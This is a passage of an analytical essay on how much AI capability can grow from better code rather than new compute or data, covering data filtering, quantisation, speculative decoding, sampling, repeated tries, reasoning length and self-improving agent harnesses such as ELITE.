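Most of the 12× gain from data should count as a gain from code, because the collections that Patel and Han compared are mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. UltraFineWeb consists of pages chosen from a far larger part of the web by a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The pages already existed, and the program that chose them improved. If the 12× were counted separately from code, the gain from rewriting code would be much smaller than the total.

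An AI system could continue that work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. A system would write a filter, train a small network on the data that remains, and keep the filter if the scores rise. But if small networks benefit more from strict filtering than large ones do, this procedure would tend to choose filters that are too strict for the final run.

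Filtering also has a limit, because once the best pages are in the training set, a better filter can only select from the rest. Developers then need new text, and code alone may not be enough to get it. Millidge describes companies paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the firms that organise this work, each had revenue of about $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI companies. Developers could avoid this expense with an AI able to do the experts' work, but not just by writing better code.

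Synthetic data lies in between. A program prompts a large model to write exercises and explanations, checks them and adds the good ones to the training set. The program is code, but the knowledge comes from the large model's weights, and running that model takes compute. When the purpose is to give a smaller model the same abilities, this is close to distillation and has the same limit. Synthetic data can go further where the program can check answers independently, for example by running code or verifying a proof, because the program can then keep only the model's correct attempts, including rare ones.

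Training environments are even harder to classify as code or data. Millidge notes that companies build copies of websites, file systems and other software where a model can practise tasks and receive a score. People usually count these as data, but each one is a program, so an AI that programs well could write more of them. Self-improvement therefore depends less on whether a gain is called code or data than on whether an AI could produce it without more human experts or much more compute.

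### Changes that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han warn that 3.7× understates the value of research on models, because much of that research makes larger runs possible but does little to reduce the cost of small ones. As networks and clusters grow, training fails in new ways. Gradients can grow out of control or shrink almost to zero, memory can run out, and communication between chips can take longer than the arithmetic. When Patel and Han trained their version of GPT-3's recipe on the Pile, the gradients jumped suddenly even at small scale. Better initialisation and normalisation help prevent these gradient problems, while FlashAttention reduces the memory that long texts require.

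Compute-equivalent gain measures these changes badly. Suppose an old method works well up to 10²² FLOPs but breaks down in longer runs, and a fix solves this without affecting shorter ones. The gain from the fix is exactly 1× in every experiment below 10²² FLOPs, and it has no finite value above that point because no amount of extra compute would let the old method match the fixed one. A company planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs would need the fix.

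Such a fix helps only if the developer has the hardware for larger runs. An AI that improves its own training code on a fixed set of chips can enlarge a run only by giving it more time or a greater share of the chips. If the whole set can perform 10²⁵ FLOPs in three months, a year-long run can reach 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. A fix for problems that begin at 10²⁷ FLOPs would not help until the developer had many more chips.

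## How much faster and cheaper can the same network be run?

Better architectures, optimisers and data all require a new training run, but changes to the program that runs a finished network don't.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A language model can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip reads the network's weights from memory and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition.

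A network with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, fills 140 gigabytes and needs two H100 chips. Together the chips can read about 6.7 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 21 milliseconds. At peak speed, they would need only about 0.07 milliseconds for the 140 billion arithmetic operations behind one token, so their arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

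In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a network of this size, on two H100s. It took 31.3 seconds to read a short prompt and write 1,024 tokens, or about 31 milliseconds per token. Perfect code that still read every 16-bit weight for every token would have been only about 1.5 times as fast.

Larger gains have to come from reading less data or doing more with each read. In batching, the program collects requests from many users and computes the next token for all of them in one pass through the weights. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, and can do the same for the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs. The table shows how many short requests the 70-billion-weight network answered per dollar of H100 time.

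| Number format | One request at a time | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 142 | 5,900 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 262 | 11,100 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 299 | 10,400 |

Batching alone multiplied the output per dollar by 42, though each user waited longer. But vLLM, the widely used program in these tests, already batches requests automatically, so an AI that rewrote it could not get this gain again.

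### Storing a weight in 4 bits

With *b* bits, a program can store 2ᵇ different values. The simplest method takes a group of weights, often 128 of them, and divides the range between the smallest and the largest into equal steps. The size of one step is the scale factor:

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The program stores each weight as a whole number of steps above the group's minimum, and stores the minimum and the step size once for the group. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, one step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the minimum, so the program stores 8 and later reads the weight back as 0.10.

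One unusually large weight, called an outlier, can make rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the largest weight is 3.00, each step grows to 0.22, and only four of the sixteen values are left for the weights between −0.30 and 0.45. With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights. Activations are harder to round because some are up to 100 times the average. SmoothQuant divides these large activations by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves their product unchanged. GPTQ, a common method for weights, compensates for the error from rounding some weights by adjusting the ones not yet rounded, using sample text to estimate which errors matter.

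At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take 35 gigabytes, compared with 140 at 16 bits. If reading the weights is the only limit on speed, the network can run at most four times as fast on the same chips. At one bit each, the weights would take less than 9 gigabytes, and the network could run at most 16 times as fast.

Measured gains are usually smaller. With one request at a time, the 4-bit network in the table answered 2.1 times as many requests per dollar as the 16-bit one. Part of the shortfall probably comes from unpacking the 4-bit numbers before each multiplication, and from steps that the smaller numbers don't speed up. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the simple limit, with savings of 5 to 6 times, because it fitted on 4 chips instead of 16 and the chips spent less time exchanging results.

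### How few bits are enough?

In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, 8-bit floating-point numbers cost essentially no accuracy, and 4-bit weights kept about 99 per cent of the original score on a set of standard academic tests. Reasoning models are a harder case, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer and small errors can build up. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested several of them. These are the results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, rounded with GPTQ:

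| Network | Bits per weight | Average accuracy on six reasoning tests | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 16 | 72.5% | |
| | 4 | 71.6% | +12% |
| | 3 | 67.1% | +49% |
| 30 billion weights | 16 | 74.8% | |
| | 4 | 74.6% | +4% |
| | 3 | 74.7% | +19% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so a one-point difference means little. At 3 bits, the rounding method matters a great deal. With AWQ, an alternative to GPTQ, the smaller network's accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent and its reasoning became almost four times as long. The sample text that GPTQ uses can also matter more than one bit of precision. For the smaller network at 3 bits, replacing encyclopedia text with worked mathematics raised accuracy from 28 to 65 per cent. An automated system could easily try changes like that.

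Longer reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. The 4-bit format produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but the smaller network took 292 seconds to finish one set of problems at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits. Researchers disagree about how common longer reasoning is. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found no increase in reasoning length, while *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found little change with 4-bit weights and clearly longer reasoning at 3 bits. All three studies found that 4-bit weights mostly preserve accuracy and that the risk of losing it grows with fewer bits.

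Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, offer an explanation based on 465 small training runs. If a network has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens, rounding its weights to *P* bits afterwards adds roughly this much to the loss:

C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where C, a, b and c are constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, which is why 4 bits can look harmless and 3 bits can't. The damage also grows with the number of training tokens per weight, perhaps because a network that has learned more from its data has less room for error in each weight. Past some point, extra training makes the rounded network worse. This matters because developers now train small networks on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Llama 3 8B, for example, saw about 2,000 tokens per weight, where the rule suggests about 20. Better training and cheaper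 storage therefore work against each other to some extent.

Developers can avoid much of the damage by rounding the weights during training. The program keeps precise weights but rounds them each time it runs the network, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3 network trained this way reached 68 per cent accuracy at 3 bits, compared with 73 per cent for the 16-bit version. No method that rounded only after training came as close. Like the gain from fine-tuning, this counts as a gain from retraining.

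Several large models are now released this way, with rounding added in post-training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights. Most of them take 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Kimi reports that 4-bit weights make its K2 Thinking model generate text about twice as fast, and it reports all of the model's test scores at that precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, most of them in 4-bit form.

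The gpt-oss models use the MXFP4 format, in which each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, adding the extra quarter of a bit per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale, and was more accurate at first. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that two changes to the rounding software cut the gap from 10 per cent to less than 1, so better code made up for most of the disadvantage of the coarser format. By November, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) found that neither format was consistently better across six models.

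Going much below 4 bits looks hard. Kumar and colleagues found that low precision during training acts like a smaller network, with an effective size of

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

when only the weights have *P* bits, where γ is a constant. The first few bits add a lot and later ones add very little. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a study of training at very low precision, also models capacity as levelling off with more bits. When weights, activations and attention all have the same precision, Kumar and colleagues' best value is 7 or 8 bits. Below 4, a network would need more than four times as many weights to reach the same loss, which would use up the saving. Their largest network had only 1.7 billion weights, they kept one architecture throughout, and they describe the trends as suggestive.

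Low precision can also speed up training, provided the chip can do arithmetic in the smaller format. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) trained a network with the design of gpt-oss-20b using 4-bit arithmetic and ended with a loss of 3.335, compared with 3.328 at 16 bits. The 4-bit run needed 5 per cent more steps to reach the target loss, rather than the 20 per cent needed with the plain format. If each 4-bit step ran 1.5 times as fast, training would be about 1.4 times as fast overall. These results suggest that better rounding methods have already moved the limit Kumar and colleagues estimated.

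### A small model drafts and a large one checks

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity to speed up a single answer. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens, it also adds one of its own, so the program gets four tokens in about the time it would take to generate one.

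The method doesn't change the probabilities of what the large model would write. Suppose the small model gives the next word "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program accepts every "dog" the small model proposes, because the large model gives it a higher probability than the small one does. It accepts "cat" with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and otherwise writes "dog". "Cat" then appears 30 per cent of the time and "dog" 70 per cent, exactly as if the large model had run alone. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes the same property for vocabularies of any size.

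If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the small model drafts *k* tokens at a time, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) shows that one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is 3.4. If drafting takes a fifth as long as checking, the speed-up is 3.4/1.2, or about 2.8 times. Longer drafts help less and less, because one rejection discards everything after it. Even an infinitely long draft would yield only 1/(1 − *a*) tokens per pass, which is 5 in this case.

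Acceptance rates vary widely. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that the original experiments found rates of 0.53 to 0.82. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured only 0.52 to 0.57 when a model with 1 billion weights drafted tokens for one with 7 billion. At an acceptance rate of 0.54, the limit is 2.2 tokens per pass.

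On a real server, the gain from speculative decoding depends on how busy the server is. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for a model with 8 billion weights when the server handled one request at a time. With more than 32 requests at once, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. *JS²* (2026) found the same decline on two kinds of chip, and on a busy enough server, drafting even a single token slowed decoding down. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions on vLLM and found that checking the drafted tokens took most of the time and real gains fell well short of the theoretical maximum.

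Speculative decoding may benefit very large models more. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that, at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and the same cost per token, it raises throughput by 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3 405B.

### Attention and its memory

Besides the weights, attention scores can also add to memory traffic. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each of the network's many attention calculations can produce a table of up to 64 million scores. Older code wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it gets the same result without storing the whole table. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts the speed-up at about 3 times for some training setups and less for others.

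While a model writes, the program also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token. Long documents and long-running agents can make this cache larger than the weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. A million tokens would have taken nearly 390 gigabytes in the old design and take 0.9 in the new one. (These figures leave out a small part that doesn't grow with the length of the text.)

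Most of the last step needed a new network. *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* (2026) calculates that 4-bit storage alone would bring the cache to about 3,470 bytes per token. The remaining fourfold reduction came mainly from sharing the cache between layers, which the network has to learn during training. Existing networks can still benefit from 4-bit storage. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports 2.4 to 3 times higher peak throughput with a 4-bit cache. With the NVFP4 format, average test scores were within half a point of the 16-bit version.

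### Which gains multiply?

The gains from two improvements multiply when they remove different inefficiencies. A smaller cache works well with batching, because users can share one reading of the weights but each needs a separate cache. Cutting each user's cache to a quarter of its size makes room for up to four times as many users. The savings from sharing a cache between layers also multiply with those from storing it in fewer bits. But *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* found that a second compression scheme adds little on top of 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit format has already removed most of what the second scheme could save.

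Batching and speculative decoding both use the chips' idle arithmetic capacity, so using one leaves less for the other. In the example with 70 billion weights, the chips could process about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the 16-bit weights once. Those tokens can come from other users or from drafts. Checking eight drafted tokens for each of 32 users already takes up 256 of them, and the work spent on rejected drafts is wasted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends speculative decoding when a few users need fast answers, and batching when the aim is to serve many users at low cost. *DSpark* (2026) describes a compromise in which the program checks fewer drafted tokens when the server is busy.

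The gains from quantisation and batching partly overlap. 4-bit weights arrive four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so the chips can process only about 75 tokens each time they read the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. In the table of requests per dollar, 4-bit weights do best with one request at a time, but 8-bit weights and activations overtake them with many, because the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than the 16-bit numbers used with 4-bit weights. Quantisation and batching together still gave 78 times as many requests per dollar as the 16-bit network handling one request at a time.

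A new optimization can also gain less when the code is already efficient. In *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026), a new drafting method gained less on vLLM than on a slower program, because vLLM had already removed some of the waiting that the method exploits. Multiplying speed-ups from separate papers will therefore overstate the total, as it does for gains in training.

### Ceilings that move

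Byrnes argues that gains of this kind always have a ceiling. Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, and a stored weight needs at least one bit. For a given network on given chips, Byrnes guesses that engineers might achieve a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version, and perhaps a 3-fold gain over one that others have already worked on for months. Byrnes rejects the idea that gains could continue indefinitely at a factor of ten every two years. Quantisation fits this view, since a network that already uses 4.25 bits per weight can shrink by at most a factor of 4.25, and current evidence suggests that most of that reduction is out of reach.

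This ceiling applies only to one setup, and it can change when the workload or the hardware does. When models began to work through very long texts, their caches, which had hardly mattered before, became a bottleneck, and engineers found large savings there. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that its mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic runs no faster than plain 8-bit arithmetic on current hardware, but that future chips could make it a third more efficient. Engineers or AI systems would still have to write the code for those chips. The resulting savings are easy to count twice, once as better hardware and once as better code.

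An AI with a fixed network and a fixed set of chips can get a large one-off gain from improving the code that runs the network if that code is poor, and a modest one if it's already good.

### Why prices keep falling

The price of a given level of ability has fallen steadily for longer than such one-off gains would suggest. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token offered between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

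Some of that came from companies accepting lower profits and some from cheaper chips. To remove the first effect, the study looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, which leaves sellers little room for a markup. To remove the second, it divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3.2× a year on a test of graduate-level science (90 per cent interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× on competition mathematics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the science figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress.

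The figure is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. When the study included all downloadable models, not only those that were the best value, the adjusted price of reaching a given science score showed no clear fall. The rate also depends on the level of ability. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

More importantly, the study's figure of 3× a year counts every improvement other than hardware, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, so it doesn't measure how quickly the same network gets cheaper to run. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause of the improvement. As the largest models improve, companies use them to train better small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a large model.

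Prices give this view some support. *The Price of Progress* found only one case in which a company changed the token price of an existing proprietary model, so nearly all of the fall in proprietary prices came from new models replacing old ones. This evidence is imperfect because a company can cut the cost of running an old model without lowering its price. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a recent example of a smaller replacement. Before post-training, it roughly matches DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third as many weights and a quarter as many in use for each token. DeepSeek credits this partly to better training data, so distillation may not be the whole explanation there either.

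Nobody has directly measured how much each source contributed to the fall in prices. Prices fell 3.2× a year, which compounds to about 6× over the 19 months of data. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights could explain a factor of about two, and a seller can make that move only once. If most of the rest came from new networks, an AI that rewrote only the serving code could not keep prices falling at the same rate.

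### What cheaper running buys

A company that cuts the chip time needed to run a network by three quarters can use the same chips to run four times as many copies, or let each copy write four times as much reasoning. Speculative decoding can also help a single copy answer sooner, which is useful when each step of a task depends on the one before. Running a network more efficiently also makes some training cheaper, because in reinforcement learning the network generates huge numbers of attempts and learns from their scores.

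So far, developers have spent more than they saved. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Making a network cheaper to run does not make it more capable. For the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning, speculative decoding gives answers of the same quality, and quantisation gives answers that are usually about as good or slightly worse. The network can do something new only if the savings are used to run more copies or longer reasoning, and this leads to better answers.

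## How much more capable can the same weights become?

The code around a finished network can choose tokens more carefully, collect many answers and keep the best one, let the model reason for longer, or give it tools, all without changing the weights. Most of these methods use more computation per answer, so a fair test has to compare them with simpler methods that use the same amount of computation.

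### One setting, then a better rule

The simplest change is to adjust a setting called temperature. Before drawing a token, the engine raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how much ability better sampling can draw from small models. They compared low temperature with a method of their own, power sampling, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. These are the results for a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights:

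| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature costs nothing, and it gave about three quarters of power sampling's gain in mathematics and programming.

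Power sampling applies the exponent to whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. The first opening has probability 0.4 and leads to only one answer. The second has probability 0.6 and leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With an exponent of 2, low temperature gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole answer, which gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first, which leads to the most likely answer. This helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can lead only to continuations that are each unlikely.

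No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a formula based on the model's probabilities. After ten rewrites, it adds the next block. For an answer of L tokens, with N rewrites per block of B tokens, this takes about N × L / (4B) times as many tokens as usual. Their average answer had 679 tokens, so the program generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as usual.

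With the same amount of compute, a program could draw about nine low-temperature answers and take the most common one, but Karan and Du's main comparison leaves out this baseline. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a version of their method that resamples mainly where the model is unsure of the next token.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also favours sampling, because better training would probably have done more. The training used only mathematics problems, and it lowered another model's programming score from 21 to 13 per cent. Even on mathematics, though, sampling came within four points of the retrained model, so much of what the training added to a single answer was probably already available in the old weights. With many attempts per problem, the retrained model also lost its lead, because its answers had become too similar to each other.

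### Trying again and again

If each independent try at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent try has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with 20 tries and 95 per cent with 59. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of repeated tries, using up to 10,000 per problem, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, an open DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one try to 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one try.

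This is a large gain, but far smaller than the formula predicts. If the model had a 15.9 per cent chance on every problem, 20 tries would have solved 97 per cent of them. In practice, some problems are much harder than others, so the tries are correlated across the whole test. A failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard and that the next try will fail too. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. It solves 5 per cent on average with one try, but 20 tries solve only 44 per cent of the problems, and no number of tries solves more than half.

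Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* often follows a curve of the form

c = exp(a × kᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are negative constants. Such a curve through the two DeepSeek results would reach 70 per cent only after about 2,500 tries. The formula is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it fits some tasks badly. Some models also get nothing from extra tries. Eight small models called Pythia, for example, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries each.

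Repeated tries can still be a good use of computation. Given the same number of FLOPs, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on three of four tests, because it could try more often. The larger model did better on the fourth, competitive programming. At 2024 prices, five tries with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one try with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

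### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 10,000 answers is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Ordinary mathematics questions have no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting an answer by taking the most common one and by using a second model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the smaller Llama 3's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but accuracy after selection rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, even with the method that improved most. Part of the coverage may also be luck, since a model can produce the right short numerical answer by accident.

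Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

An imperfect checker can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker passes every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. About 11 answers in 1,000 pass, and only one of them is right. More tries don't change that ratio, so the checker has to be more reliable when right answers are rarer.

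Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five tries at each of 89 command-line tasks. Using the benchmark's own tests to pick the answer raised the average score from 67.6 to 82.0 per cent. Having the models judge their own answers raised it only from 68.2 to 72.3 per cent. People using agents for real work rarely have perfect tests, so the realistic gain is probably between the two.

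### Checking an answer before it is finished

A program can avoid many wasted tries by checking partial answers. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 times, so the model has to write about 10,000 steps on average to get a correct solution. If the program can check every step and redo only the failures, the average falls to 20.

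In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and the program continues from the most promising ones. On a number puzzle, this probably took more than 100 times as much computation as a single reasoned answer, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). A more elaborate search called LATS also runs the code the model writes and uses the results to guide the next attempt. With about 80 times the usual computation, LATS enabled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on a programming test, even though training GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute. GPT-4 had only a few worked examples to help it.

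The savings depend on how well the program can judge unfinished work. In 2023, researchers collected human judgements on about 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning and trained a model to predict them. Choosing answers with this model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than choosing with a model trained only on final answers. An AI rewriting its own code couldn't replace the thousands of hours of human work behind these judgements unless it could already judge the steps itself.

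### Reasoning for longer

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If it writes out intermediate results before answering, it can do more arithmetic in total, and later tokens can use the earlier results. In 2022, researchers showed that a few examples of written reasoning in the prompt were enough to make large models do this. On some mathematics tests, this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of a Google model with 62 billion weights more than switching to a version with 540 billion weights did.

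Developers later trained models to reason this way. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of such models, which is how many times more compute an ordinary model would need to match their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of older models from the same company and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. The estimated gain for o1 on graduate-level science questions is about 9×. Across several models and tests, the central estimate is about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

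Only part of this gain comes from the same weights, because the developers also retrained the models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended reasoning on or off, so Epoch AI could compare both modes with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Retraining and longer reasoning contributed about equally. If the two gains multiply to 10×, each is roughly 3×. Extended reasoning made the output 10 to 20 times as long, which is a lot of extra text for a 3× gain.

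This split assumes that the newer model was the older one with added reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Longer reasoning may also work this well only because the model was trained to do it. If so, older weights would gain less from the same extra tokens. The gain depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and scores for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken barely changed.

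### Tools, memory and a common price

Some methods give a model information or abilities that its weights lack. A calculator makes arithmetic exact, and a search tool can find facts that the model never learned or that changed after training. Memory lets an agent keep notes that no longer fit in its prompt.

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to price such methods alongside prompting, search and answer selection. They looked for cases in published papers where a smaller model with the method beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute then gives a lower bound on the gain. Most of the methods they could price were worth more than 5×, and several were worth more than 20×. Here are some of their estimates:

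| Method | Gain in training compute | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2× to over 26× | None | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| LATS | Over 10× on programming | None | 80× |
| A trained checker picks from 100 answers | Over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Calculator, search and other tools | None to over 20× | 0.1% | 1× |
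| Retrieval of similar text | Almost none to over 43× | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |

The last three methods in the table include some fine-tuning, so their gains come from cheap retraining. In the versions whose costs Davidson and colleagues estimated, only the first three methods leave all the weights unchanged, and all three make answers much more expensive.

The estimates also have weaknesses, most of which make them too high. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Google's 540-billion-weight model had seen too little text for its size, so beating it was easier than its training compute suggests. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for chain of thought with newer models, the gain was smaller. On some tests, a larger training run hardly helps, which inflates the formula's result. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting, the formula gave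 a gain of 1.2 million× on competition mathematics, which Davidson and colleagues call implausible. They also expect the combined gain from several methods to be much lower than the product of the separate gains, though they had too little data to measure the overlap.

Measuring a method's gain in training compute also leaves out the compute needed to run it. Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute to train a model and one to run it. A method that improves the model as much as ten times the training compute would, but makes every answer take ten times the compute, brings the total to 11 units. The developer could instead train with ten times the compute, which by the Chinchilla rule means a network about 3.2 times as large. Training and running that network would take about 13 units, so the two options use nearly the same amount of compute. The method is the better choice if the developer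 runs the model less than this, and the larger training run is better if the developer runs it much more.

### What a better harness adds

A complete harness combines many of these methods and controls how the model sees and acts on its task. Changing the harness can make a large difference even for a leading model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The change of setup produced the gain of almost 30 points, but the two scores don't show which part of the adapted setup helped or how much more computation it used.

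*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes its changes in more detail. In its system, ELITE, a model improves the harness it runs in. In each round, the model proposes up to seven changes and writes each one as a separate program. Automatic checks remove versions that don't run properly, and the model combines compatible ideas from the others into a new harness. The system doesn't use benchmark results to guide these changes. Ren and colleagues tested the harnesses before and after up to ten rounds, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from each of two other programming tests.

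| Model and starting harness | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, basic harness | 60.0% → 85.6% | 64.0% → 73.3% | 64.0% → 69.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, basic harness | 33.3% → 45.6% | 48.0% → 56.7% | 50.0% → 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, mini-swe-agent | 71.7% → 83.3% | 70.0% → 78.0% | 72.0% → 78.0% |

The largest gain, from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, started from a poor harness. The model had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, and the viewing tool cut off files after 10,000 characters. In one run, Ren and colleagues tested the first seven changes separately. Six raised the score to between 77 and 83 per cent, and the seventh cut it to 3 per cent. The first combined harness reached 81.7 per cent, and the four later updates added only 5 points.

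Many of the improvements were ordinary repairs. One let the model see whether a command had failed, and another let it read very long output without the tool timing out. Without repairs like these, a model is missing information that it can't recover by reasoning better.

The result for Claude Opus 5.5 better indicates how much can still be gained once people have built a decent harness. The model solved seven more of the 60 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, four more of the 50 on SWE-bench Verified and three more of the 50 on Polyglot. These gains come from a single run, so each could be partly luck, but scores rose on all three benchmarks.

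### Does the gain survive outside the test?

Ren and colleagues also ran two older systems that choose which changes to keep based on scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these systems raised the score on those tasks by 27 and 28 points, slightly more than ELITE did. On the other two tests, the harnesses they produced scored within 1.3 points of the starting harnesses. This looks like overfitting, in which a system adapts to the peculiarities of one test instead of becoming better at programming.

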